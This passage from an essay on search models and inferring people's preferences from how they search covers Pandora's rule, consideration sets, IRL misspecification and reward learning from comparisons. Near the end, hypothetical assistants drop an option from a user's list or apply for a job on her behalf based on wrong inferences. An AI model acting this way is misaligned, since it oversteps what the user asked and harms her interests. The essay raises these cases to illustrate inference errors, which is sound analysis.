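An observer also needs to know whether people can take something they haven't examined. Suppose X is 80 and someone opens the risky box first. If she has to open a box before taking it, Pandora's rule implies that the risky box's prize is worth at least 120 coins to her. If she can take the safe box unopened, the prize could be worth as little as 80.

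### Deciding in advance how many options to examine

Pandora and the satisficer both search *sequentially*: after each option, they decide whether to examine another. In *simultaneous search*, a person decides at the start which options to examine, examines them all and takes the best. If she examines a set of k options, and the first is free, she chooses the set with the highest value of

E[value of the best option in the set] − (k − 1)c.

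If she plans ahead this way, she keeps paying for information even after an excellent first result. Such a plan makes more sense when she has little time or a seller might turn her down.

Maria read the advert for B and then the one for C before taking B. Because she kept reading after seeing B, the observer could infer an upper limit on B's value. If she had planned from the start to read both adverts, the observer could not infer that limit, but could still infer that she preferred B to C.

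*Simultaneous or Sequential?* (Honka and Chintagunta, 2015) shows how to tell the two methods apart without knowing the order of search. Suppose people shopping for car insurance know the distribution of each company's prices but have to contact a company to learn its actual price. Half of all quotes are below the price they expected. If people search simultaneously, about half the quotes they collect should be below that price, however many they collect. If they search sequentially, people who stop after one quote usually do so because it was low. In the paper's simulations of sequential search among companies that differed in more than price, 87% of people who stopped after one quote had received a lower price than they expected. The share of quotes below the expected price fell to 50% for people who collected two and 40% for those who collected three.

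They applied the test to a survey of US car insurance customers from 2006 and 2007, who considered about three companies on average, including their existing insurer. About half the quotes were below the expected price, whether people had collected few or many. The simultaneous model also fitted the data better, with an estimated search cost of about $42 per quote.

When the researchers instead assumed sequential search, the estimated search cost and weight on price were both very small, because people who search simultaneously often collect more quotes after receiving a low one. In a sequential model, they would do this only if their search cost were almost zero or they hardly cared about price. An observer who wrongly assumed sequential search could therefore conclude that customers who cared about price were nearly indifferent to it.

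The error also affects predictions. With the same estimated preferences and search cost, Honka and Chintagunta predict that people would consider 1.74 companies on average if they searched sequentially and 2.99 if they searched simultaneously.

The evidence for simultaneous search depends on how well the researchers estimated the prices people expected. They calculated these from what existing insurers charged customers with similar characteristics, and assumed that people knew the distribution of prices. The test fails if people's expectations differ in ways the researchers can't observe. The test also assumes that people search only for price, which is plausible for customers who already have insurance and seldom change their coverage.

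Insurance may also be unusual because customers usually receive a renewal offer about a month before their policy ends, which gives them a deadline. Customers may also differ in how they search. When Honka and Chintagunta allowed for two groups, using credit scores to help predict who belonged to each, they estimated that 88% of customers searched simultaneously. Their model doesn't allow a person to collect two quotes as planned and then decide whether to continue.

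Data on the order of search make the test easier. Honka and Chintagunta credit De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest with showing that the search method can be identified from records of what people examined, the order in which they examined it, and what they bought. Web browsing data can provide these records.

### Choosing a snack in three seconds

In the experiments with money, the researchers chose the values. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) studied choices among snacks, which people valued for their own reasons. Forty-one hungry students rated 70 familiar snacks from −5 to 5 by how much they would like to eat them after the experiment. Each student then made 75 choices from sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Afterwards, each student had the chance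 to eat the snack they had picked in one of those choices.

The researchers compared three models. In the first, search has no cost, so students look at as many snacks as they can in the time available and take the best. In the second, they satisfice. In the third, they may stop after any snack, and the probability of stopping rises with the time spent and the value of the best snack so far.

Eye tracking can test two predictions of satisficing. Students who choose before time runs out should always take a snack above the level they consider good enough, and they should never return to a snack above that level after looking at others. The data fit the third model, but not satisficing or searching for as long as possible. Students were good at choosing the best snack they had seen, so the other two models failed because of their stopping rules.

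Random stopping makes each decision to continue weaker evidence of what a person values. If Maria keeps reading after she finds job B, a satisficing model with a fixed level implies that B isn't good enough for her. Under the third model, B may still be good enough on most occasions. An observer would need to see many searches to learn how the value of what she has found affects her chance of stopping.

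Students looked at the snacks in an order unrelated to how much they liked them. They tended to look first and more often at certain places on the screen, and they chose snacks in those places more often. Reutskaja and colleagues had placed the snacks at random, so an observer who knew only the choices would have mistaken some of the effect of position for a preference. However, the students had only three seconds, and with more time they might have searched more deliberately or set a stable standard.

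### From known payoffs to unknown values

The researchers in these experiments still had to make assumptions about what people wanted. Caplin and colleagues assumed that students preferred more money to less, and Reutskaja and colleagues assumed that students' ratings reflected how much they wanted each snack. Few people would dispute either assumption, and together with the data they let researchers test the search rule separately from the values. Without the first assumption, the researchers could not have ruled out that students who missed the largest sum disliked money and were fairly bad at avoiding it.

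An observer can apply the results to Maria only by assuming that she searches for jobs roughly as students search for sums of money or snacks. This is most plausible for choices among options that people have examined, because in both kinds of experiment people mostly took the best option they had seen. An observer who assumes only that Maria does the same can infer that she prefers B to C when she has read both adverts. A person who searches simultaneously also compares the examined options at the end.

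The case for inferring values from stopping decisions is weaker. Better options made people more likely to stop in the experiments with sums and snacks, but apparently not in the insurance data. Even where value mattered, the value at which people stopped depended on the length of the list. An observer would need evidence about how people search in Maria's kind of market before inferring anything from when she stops. Inferring values from the order of search is riskier still, because people often looked first at whatever was at the top or offered the best immediate gain.

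The laboratory also removes some of the difficulties of ordinary search. Students saw the distribution of values or knew the probability of each prize, so mistaken beliefs about the options were less likely to affect their search. Maria has to guess what jobs are available and may change her standards as she learns more. She may search more carefully than the students because a job matters more to her than a few dollars, but she would still be guessing about the jobs she hasn't seen.

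The most useful experiments hide known values from the inference method and then compare its estimates with them, as Abaluck and colleagues did with e-book discounts. But everyone values a dollar of discount the same way, and someone who reveals a discount learns exactly what it is worth. By contrast, people may disagree about how good a feature of a job is, and may be unsure how much they care about it themselves.

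Caplin and colleagues' complex sums come closer to this situation. When students who worked from the top down selected an option, they should have examined everything above it and found nothing better. This was true about 92% of the time for simple sums but only about 58% for complex ones, probably because students skipped some of the complex sums or only partly worked them out.

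## Actions that are never listed, and evaluations that stay incomplete

In most of these experiments, the options were on a screen from the start, and Weitzman's Pandora knows about every box before she opens any. Maria may not know about all the jobs she could take, and nobody gives her a list of things she could do with her life. She has to think of retraining as a nurse before she can find out what it would involve. Unlike Pandora, she can also accept a job without reading the whole advert. Each difference changes what an observer can infer from her search.

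### Discovering options before examining them

Greminger (2019), in *Optimal Search and Discovery*, studies a shopper who is aware of only a few products at first. She can *discover* more, for example by scrolling down a list, and see part of their value. She can then *inspect* a discovered product to learn the rest. Both actions take effort, and she can buy only what she has inspected.

Greminger proves that a version of Pandora's rule is still optimal if the shopper's beliefs about undiscovered products don't change as she searches. Discovery gets a reservation value of its own, and at each step she takes the action with the highest value. If each discovery reveals one product, the earlier reasoning about closed boxes gives this value. Let d be the cost of a discovery and w the effective value of the product it reveals, which already accounts for the cost of inspecting it. The reservation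 value of discovery, z, then satisfies

d = E[max(w − z, 0)].

Suppose Maria is scrolling through an endless list of jobs. A job's title is worth 2 or 6 to her and its hours are worth 0 or 4, with every combination equally likely. She sees the title when she discovers a job, and reading the advert to learn the hours costs 1. The effective values are therefore 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Cost of discovering a job | Reservation value of discovery | Adverts she reads | Job she takes |
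|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | Those with the better title | The first with the better title and better hours |
| 1 | 5 | Those with the better title | The first with the better title, whatever its hours |

When the discovery cost is 1, Maria may settle for a job worth 6 although the list contains many more with the better title. An observer who assumes she knew about them all will think she found their adverts too tiring to read. That explanation requires a reading cost of at least 2, twice the true cost. Greminger similarly finds that a model that ignores limited awareness overestimates search costs.

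Limited awareness also weakens the link between popularity and value. Making a product's visible features more attractive doesn't increase its sales among people who never discover it. Products further down a list sell less even if the people who reach them like them just as much.

Scrolling data can help test Greminger's model, in which a shopper never goes back to inspect a product she discovered earlier and passed over unless she has reached the end of the list. Many returns before that point would be evidence against the model. *Flexible Use of Sequential Search Data* (Zhang, 2024) shows how to estimate preferences from logs that record both discoveries and inspections, by letting each discovery change the set of options the shopper is ranking.

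### Which actions come to mind

When people have to think of the options themselves, some come to mind much more readily than others. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review research across the cognitive sciences and conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

*What Comes to Mind?*, by Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested a similar idea. In the first, people gave the first quantity that came to mind for everyday behaviours, such as how many hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers reflected a mix of what they thought was likely and what they thought was good.

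In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. They argue that people first think of a few options with high *cached values*, then work out which of these would be best in the present situation. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an option has generally been, and using it takes little effort. If Maria has hurt her back, the first jobs she thinks of may include physical work she used to enjoy, and she may rule it out only when she considers what it would involve now.

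If this is right, the consideration set is itself evidence of what a person values. For illustration, suppose that the chance that option a comes to mind first is proportional to

f(a) × exp(V(a)),

where f(a) measures how common the option is and V(a) is its cached value. Nursing is ten times as common as beekeeping, but it comes to Maria's mind first only twice as often. Then exp(V(beekeeping) − V(nursing)) must be 10/2 = 5, so beekeeping has the higher cached value, by about 1.6. The observer can infer this even if Maria chooses neither. By contrast, the fact that Pandora knows about a box implies nothing about its value.

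*Inverse option generation* investigates whether ordinary people make this inference when an uncommon idea comes to someone's mind. In *Who Likes It More?*, people inferred that someone with a small consideration set liked each option in it more, but that someone with a large set liked the whole category more. These results concern what people believe about others, and those beliefs may be wrong.

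This kind of evidence is an imperfect measure of what a person values. A cached value reflects past experience, so it may be out of date, and Maria may never think of a job she would love because she has never come across anyone who does it. She may also think of jobs she doesn't like. In three of their studies, Morris and colleagues found that options with extreme cached values also tended to come to mind, in addition to the main effect of high value. Memory matters as well as value, since a model that combines memory retrieval with valuation predicts open-ended decisions better than a model of either alone, according to the Kayser Lab's *New paper* (2021).

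Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes a study by Tracey Mills and a co-author in which value seems to matter less. The researchers asked people to imagine taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, striking and dangerous animals still came to mind first, but people then chose something cute. An observer who knew only their first thoughts would have picked an animal likely to frighten the children. When first thoughts and final choices conflict like this, the choices are better evidence of what people want in that situation.

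### Taking an option without examining it

People often accept things they haven't examined. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) gives the example of a student who can visit the schools that have admitted him but doesn't have to. Each visit costs 0.25 and shows him how much he would value the school. His outside option is worth 0.

| School | Possible values | Probabilities | Average value | Reservation value |
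|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

He should visit B first, because he can attend a school without visiting it. If he had to visit a school before attending it, he should visit A first. If B is worth 0, he can go to A without visiting it, because A is certain to be better than 0. If B is worth 3, he should visit A to find out whether it is worth 5. Starting with B gives him 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 if he starts with A.

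As with the risky and safe boxes in the laboratory, an observer will misread this order if they wrongly assume that the agent must examine an option before taking it. If this observer knew everything except how good A could be, they would infer that its best value is at most 3.5, when it is actually 5.

To describe when someone should take an option unexamined, Doval adds a second number, the *backup value* b, which satisfies

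c = E[max(b − v, 0)].

When a person has only one option besides her fallback, she should take that option unexamined if the fallback is worth less than b, examine it if the fallback is worth between b and the reservation value, and keep the fallback if it is worth more than the reservation value. For school A, b is 2 and the reservation value is 4. A person may therefore leave an option unexamined either because it looks bad or because it looks good enough to take without checking.

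With several options, these numbers don't determine the best policy. Doval adds a school C, which has a 5% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 1.5 or 0. The student should visit C first, then A if C is worth 1.5 or B if C is worth 0. No fixed ranking of the schools produces both orders. Pandora's original rule still works in some cases, for example when every option costs the same to examine and each option's value differs from its average by an amount drawn from the same symmetric distribution.

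Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, therefore study simpler *committing policies*. Before starting, the searcher decides which boxes she will never open and the order in which she will open the others. She can't take any of those others without opening it first. She never needs to commit to leaving more than one box closed, so with n boxes she has only n + 1 plans to compare, and Pandora's rule solves each one. They prove that the best such plan always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Guha and colleagues had already shown that the guarantee is 80%, in work on wireless networks that most later researchers didn't know about.

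### When examining one option changes beliefs about another

Each of Pandora's boxes keeps the same reservation value throughout the search because she learns nothing about the others by opening one. Maria, however, may learn from one advert that a whole industry pays badly, so the value of reading each remaining advert depends on everything she has read so far.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is in exactly one of four boxes, each equally likely, and opening a box costs 3. Opening only one box would lose 0.25 × 10 − 3 = −0.5 on average. But, as when Maria looked for her keys, each failure raises the probability for each remaining box, from 1/4 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. If Pandora keeps going until she finds the prize, she opens 2.5 boxes on average, pays 7.5 and gains a net 2.5.

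The search is worthwhile for any prize worth more than 7.5, but an observer who treats the boxes as independent will conclude from the first opening that the prize must be worth at least 3/0.25 = 12.

In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) show that when there is at most one prize, boxes should still be opened in descending order of reservation value, as Pandora's rule prescribes. This order matches the rule for finding lost keys, which is to start with the box that has the highest ratio of probability to cost. But reservation values no longer determine when to stop, because finding one box empty changes the probability that the others contain the prize.

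Options can also be related by similarity. In *Rediscovery*, Banchio and Malladi (2025) consider a searcher who knows only that options with similar attributes have similar quality. Under the policies they find to guard against the worst case, she searches in one direction, stops when she reaches a threshold and never returns to an earlier find. In *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2023), the amount of search rises and then falls as the problem becomes more complex. A short search could therefore mean that the problem was easy or that it was nearly hopeless.

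When options can be related in arbitrary ways, researchers have found approximate solutions to some versions of the problem. If the aim is to minimise the price paid plus search costs, Beyhaghi and Cai report that a generalised Weitzman policy comes within a constant factor of the best policy that searches in a fixed order. Doing nearly as well as the best policy that can change its order may require an enormous number of samples from the joint distribution. If the aim is to maximise value minus search costs, no efficient method can guarantee even a constant fraction of what the best fixed order achieves. In such cases, an observer may be unable to work out what an optimal searcher would do in order to compare Maria with one.

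### Examining an option a little at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues also allow boxes with several stages of inspection. Pandora can abandon a box after any stage, but she has to complete every stage before taking its prize. Each stage has its own reservation value, and she always continues with the box whose current reservation value is highest.

For example, a job is worth 12 to Maria with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Reading the whole advert at once costs 2, so its reservation value is 12 − 2/0.25 = 4. Now suppose she can skim it for 0.5 and then decide whether to read the rest for 1.5. Skimming rules out the job half the time and never rules out a good one. If the job passes, its chance of being good is 0.5, and finishing the advert has a reservation value of 12 − 1.5/0.5 = 9. The reservation value before skimming satisfies

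0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 × (9 − z),

so z is 7. Being able to give up early makes Maria more willing to start.

When she clicks on this advert, she may read all of it or stop after a few lines. An observer who assumes that she learns a job's full value from every click could conclude that she knew all about a job she had barely looked at. Data on how long she spent on each page, or how far she scrolled, would help to separate these cases.

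The models become much harder if people can also take an option after examining only part of it. In a model by Ke and Villas-Boas that Beyhaghi and Cai describe, information arrives gradually and the searcher can stop and take an option at any time. The best policy can be complicated even with two boxes and an outside option. Doval describes a related model in which the searcher can examine the same box repeatedly and receives an imperfect signal each time. The searcher may prefer to start with a box that has a low index. So if Maria returns to an advert, she may like the job, or she may only be unsure about it still.

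### Searching without knowing the odds

Maria may have no idea how likely an unfamiliar job is to suit her. Auster and Che study a searcher faced with boxes that each contain either a prize worth R or nothing. She assigns no probabilities to the prizes and tries to minimise her largest possible regret. Her regret is the difference between what she gets and what she could have got if she had known what was in every box.

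With one box, suppose she opens it with probability α. If the box is empty, her expected regret is αc, because she may waste the cost of opening it. If it contains the prize, her expected regret is (1 − α)(R − c), because she may miss it. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which gives

α = (R − c)/R.

With several boxes, the searcher can also regret looking in the wrong place. There is always a worst case with at most one prize, because removing all but the cheapest prize to find makes no difference to someone who knows where that prize is, but makes the search harder for someone who doesn't. If the boxes cost the same to open, she opens them in random order, because with any fixed order the prize could be in the last box.

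When n boxes have almost exactly the same cost c, the probability that she starts searching is close to

(R − c) / (R + (n − 1)c/2),

provided that R is greater than (n + 1)c/2, the average cost of finding a prize that is certainly in one of the boxes. Once she starts, she continues until she finds the prize or runs out of boxes. If R is smaller than this average cost, she almost never starts. With a prize worth 10 and a cost of 2 per box, the formula gives:

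| Number of boxes | Probability of starting to search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 10 | Almost 0 |

Adding a box never makes Pandora less willing to start searching, since she can ignore it. The regret model, by contrast, offers an explanation for *choice overload*, in which people faced with too many options choose none. In one field experiment, shoppers were less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 varieties than from one of six. Auster and Che acknowledge that the effect doesn't appear everywhere.

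Large differences in cost help the searcher by giving her a reason to start with the lowest-cost boxes. She treats boxes with similar costs as a block and searches either all of them, in random order, or none of them. Lowering the cost of every box can therefore reduce search if it also makes their costs more similar. A recommendation could increase search by suggesting where to start.

If Maria closes a jobs site after seeing ten similar adverts, an observer using Weitzman's model will infer that the jobs looked unpromising or that reading about them was too much effort. In the regret model, she may leave because she doesn't know where to start. The observer could test this by showing her only four of the adverts. If she starts reading, low values and high search costs can't be the whole explanation, since neither has changed. But she may read the adverts in a random order, which wouldn't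 show which jobs she expects to like.

Some of these results depend on the searcher being able to commit to a plan. If she reconsiders after every empty box, adding options can sometimes make her more likely to start, although she still gives up when there are enough of them. The prediction for large sets is more robust. Auster and Che show that she also stays out if prizes can take any value between 0 and R. If the boxes are independent and equally likely to contain a prize, but she doesn't know how likely, her probability of starting falls towards zero as the number of boxes grows.

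### The cost of deciding how to search

These extensions raise an objection to the whole approach. The models account for the effort of examining options by assuming that people search optimally, but working out the optimal search also takes effort. If reading every advert is too much effort for Maria, why assume that she can solve the harder problem of which adverts to read?

Adding the cost of planning to the model still leaves the evaluation incomplete. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking about it takes effort, so she also has to decide how to think about it. Choosing a method takes effort too, so she has to decide how to choose one, and so on without end. This makes it unclear which of these problems she faces and whether any action counts as a rational solution.

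One response is to follow the sequence of problems to its end. Barton Lipman shows that, after enough levels, the problems converge to a limit that includes every way of deliberating, where the agent can choose the best option. Philippe Mongin looks for cases in which every level of deliberation above a certain point leads to the same action. On both approaches, an action is rational because rational deliberation produced it.

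Thorstad doubts that people with limited minds face such an elaborate problem. He also objects that this response can't separate a good decision about how to think from the bad thinking that sometimes follows. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. It may be sensible to trust quick answers most of the time, since checking them all would take too much effort, but 10 cents is still the wrong answer.

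Jon Elster proposed that people stop deliberating at some level and take an action that is good enough. Thorstad replies that this only moves the problem, because a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and an order in which to examine her options, and she could deliberate about both.

His own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no other available action would be better, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way would be better once we count the effort each takes. People probably face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at higher ones. The problem at each level can have its own solution, so nobody has to solve the whole series at once.

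This separation helps an observer who wants to infer values. Maria's decision to read one page of adverts may have been sensible even though job A would have been better for her than job B. If we called her choice of B rational because her search was, we might also mistake it for a reliable sign of what she wants. Thorstad gives the example of a satisficer who takes a barely satisfactory hotel room over an excellent one because the excellent one is a mile too far from a conference. He thinks she would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out, and an observer could check whether she did.

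Thorstad's argument is about what makes a decision rational, but the observer needs to know how Maria actually searches, which the argument doesn't establish. She could conceivably follow Pandora's rule out of habit, without calculating anything, because the rule is simple and uses one number for each box. Habit is much less likely to lead her to the best policy in problems that computer scientists can't solve efficiently.

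The observer might assume instead that she searches almost optimally, but, as in the game with the long shot, very different policies can have nearly the same payoff. In the example with schools A and B, the best committing policy visits A first, and its payoff is only about 2% lower than that of the best policy overall, which starts with B. A student could reasonably use the committing policy to save thought. But an observer who assumed fully optimal search, and knew everything except how good A could be, would find no value for A's best outcome that explained why he went there first.

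## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong consideration set

An observer who can't work out how someone searches may ignore search, as most economic models of demand do. In the earlier example with boxes A, B and C, ignoring search makes the box with the biggest prize look worse than nothing.

### A logit model of Pandora's choices

Pandora takes the prize from A 50% of the time, from B 40% of the time and from C 1% of the time, and she ends with nothing 9% of the time. Suppose an observer who knows only these frequencies fits a logit model, in which she considers all four outcomes every time. If the utility of ending with nothing is 0, the utility of a box is

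u = log(share who choose the box / share who end with nothing).

This gives log(0.5/0.09) = 1.7 for A, log(0.4/0.09) = 1.5 for B and log(0.01/0.09) = −2.2 for C.

The observer concludes that Pandora would rather have nothing than C. But C never contains anything worth less than 0, and it contains 20, the best prize of all, one time in ten. Pandora takes that prize whenever she finds it, but she seldom opens C.

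Now suppose Pandora can look inside C for free. An assistant that relies on the fitted utilities has no reason to tell her this, and might even remove C from her list to save her time. Removing C would lower her expected net payoff from 7.76 to 6.4, a loss of 1.36, while removing A would lower it by 1.44. But by the logit model's usual measure of benefit, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the utilities, the loss from removing A would be about 70 times the loss from removing C.

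The observer can get better estimates by finding out which boxes Pandora opened, or by letting her see inside them all:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prize | 5 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Fitted utility, assuming she opened every box | 1.7 | 1.5 | −2.2 |
| Fitted utility, using the boxes she actually opened | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Fitted utility, when she can see inside every box for free | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

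With either change, C ranks above taking nothing. The third row is still distorted, because what Pandora opens depends on what she has already found. She opens B only after finding A empty, so B seems to beat A every time she considers both.

### Which mistakes about the options do harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the observer's model of an agent and how the agent actually chooses. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, so she buys it, even though it costs more and contains fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

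Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the consideration set by how the observer's assumed set overlaps with the person's actual one, and by whether the person considered the best option in the two sets combined. They ignore cases where she picks something the observer thought impossible, since the observer would then know that the model was wrong.

"Inferring Values from Boundedly Rational Agents with Costly Search Models" tests each class in four simulated grids, where a person travels from one corner to the opposite corner across squares with different amounts of lava. The simulated person takes the best route she has considered. The robot uses a logit model to infer how much she dislikes lava and how she values time spent on the grid, and then plans its own route. Regret is how much worse the robot does than it would have with the right set of options.

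| Class | Options the observer assumes | Did she consider the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of those she considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of those she considered, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of those she considered, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of those she considered, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of those she considered, plus others | No | 2.06 |

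The median regret was 0 in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's performance. The averages differ mainly because of a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

If the person considered the best option, wrongly assuming that she also considered worse ones does little harm and can even help the observer. She would have rejected the worse options anyway, so the observer correctly infers that she prefers her choice to them, even though she never compared them.

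Freedman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is zero. If a person would make the same choice from two sets of options, X and Y, then assuming Y when she considered X and assuming X when she considered Y change the robot's payoff by equal and opposite amounts. The two mistakes cancel out if they are equally common. But an observer who always assumes full information makes mistakes in only one direction. The theorem also doesn't apply if the person missed an option that she would have preferred.

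Maria missed such an option when she took job B without seeing the advert for A. Pandora misses one in 9% of searches, when she leaves the prize of 20 in a closed box. She opens every box in 10% of searches, and in the other 81% she leaves boxes closed but still finds the best prize. An observer who assumes that she always opens every box is therefore wrong in 90% of searches, but misled about her favourite in only 9%. That 9% is enough to put C below nothing in the logit model.

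In the worst cases, the observer infers the opposite of the person's true preferences. Suppose Maria reads adverts for job D, worth 3 to her, and job C, worth 5, and takes C. Of jobs A, B and C, she values C least. If the observer thinks she chose among those three, the simplest explanation for her choice is that she ranks them in the opposite order. If the observer had assumed that she also considered D, her choice of C over D would have been some evidence for the right ranking. In one of the simulations, the person had considered only poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys.

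Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options. This avoids the worst cases, but the logit model of Pandora's choices assumes she considers every option and still gets C badly wrong. Most of the simulations used random sets of options, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Someone who searches tends to miss the same options repeatedly, so more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

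### How accurate the model has to be

An observer can also be wrong about how people choose among the options they consider. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes an observer with unlimited data can afford:

- An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally can't afford any mistake about this.
- An observer who uses the logit model will find the best policy if the agent takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and takes every action at least sometimes.
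- To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs the agent to follow the logit model exactly, but can be wrong about how random her choices are.

Maria doesn't meet the second condition, because A is best for her and she always takes B. If she read to the fifth page on most days, she would take A most often, and the observer would correctly identify A as her favourite but might still rank B and C in the wrong order.

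Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors can be. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if behaviour changes continuously with reward, as in the logit model, an arbitrarily small error in the observer's model of behaviour can lead to an inferred reward whose distance from the true one is close to 1.

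A small error in the observer's model can reverse the inferred preference when the agent is nearly indifferent. Suppose she chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, and the model is off by 0.2 percentage points. The observer will infer that she prefers B. The distance ignores the strength of preferences, so this counts as a complete reversal, even though she would be almost as well off with B.

The result for discount factors is more worrying. An observer who gets an agent's discount factor even slightly wrong may infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. The potential terms in the earlier formula for equivalent rewards cancel only if the observer uses the right discount factor. Otherwise a small fraction of each term remains, and because the terms can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can be too. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid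 this problem if the true one is still among them.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. Their negative result depends on a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer expects, except at the very actions that the observer happens to see. They consider this contrived, and prove that under a further condition the error in the inferred reward can't be much larger than the error in the model. If θ\* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, then

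E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the observer's model of it. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c > 0 as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again.

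Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the observer's model of human behavior affect the inferred reward. They used simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too little about the future, and recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The inferred reward improved as the model came closer to how people behaved, with no sign of sudden large errors.

Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold. Strong log-concavity doesn't hold for satisficing. If Maria takes the first job worth at least 7, raising A's value from 10 to 20 doesn't change how often she takes it. The curve is flat there, so c can't be positive and the bound doesn't apply.

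*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a reason to use a search model even if the observer doesn't know the exact search costs. In its simulations, wrongly assuming logit choice made the inferred rewards much less accurate, but in many cases a model with the right kind of irrationality and the wrong parameter did much better than the logit model. To illustrate, suppose the observer knows that Pandora's box C has a reservation value of 5 and contains a prize one time in ten, but thinks it costs 1 to open instead of 1.5. The observer will infer a prize of 5 + 1/0.1 = 15 instead of 20, but will still infer that it is the best of the three.

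### Differences that are hard to notice

Recent papers have extended the problem to options that people look at without noticing everything that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that companies use to train language models, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual method fits a logit model with one score for each answer. Xing instead writes the log-odds that a person picks the first answer as

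η + β × (difference in value),

where β is how well the person notices the difference in this particular pair and η is any tendency to pick the first answer regardless of its value. If people split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see.

In a version of Xing's example, Maria compares jobs two at a time. Job A is better than B, which is better than C. The difference between B and C is obvious, but A's advantages are in the small print.

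| Pair | How often she picks the better job |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 60% |
| B and C | 88% |

She usually picks the better job in every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A. If she sees each pair equally often, B wins more comparisons overall because it beats C so often. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Xing also proves that an observer can't separate values from attention and default tendencies from choices alone. Xing further proves that if β is half as large, the observer may need about four times as many comparisons to tell which option is better.

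Xing looked for this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone. This is good evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence that attention is the cause, because, as Xing acknowledges, combining votes from different people on different questions could produce the same pattern.

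Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer, so the times added information. But the experiment varied only the size of the difference and not how well hidden it was, and someone who can't find a large hidden difference may take as long as someone comparing equal options.

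*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that an observer who ignores which items people encountered will confuse exposure with preference. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) proposes limiting the consideration set to options that people have chosen in the past. In a logit model, the relative odds of two options don't depend on which others a person considers, so the observer can leave some out and still compare the rest. This avoids treating unseen options as rejected ones, but the observer can't learn anything about how Maria values a job she has never chosen.

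*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer can cope with an agent who is slightly mistaken about her aims if a single reward close to the true one explains her behaviour in every environment. Maria's search doesn't meet this condition, because she behaves as if B were her favourite when A's advert is on the fifth page, and as if A were her favourite when it is on the first.

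### Mistaking a dislike for an oversight

An observer who knows that people overlook options can make the opposite mistake and assume that someone overlooked an option she actually rejected. Suppose the title of job A mentions night shifts, which Maria hates. She sees the title, doesn't open the advert and takes job B. An observer who knows only which adverts she opened and which job she took can't distinguish her from someone who would love A but never got as far as the fifth page. An assistant that assumes she overlooked A may apply for it on her behalf and commit her to a job she has already rejected.

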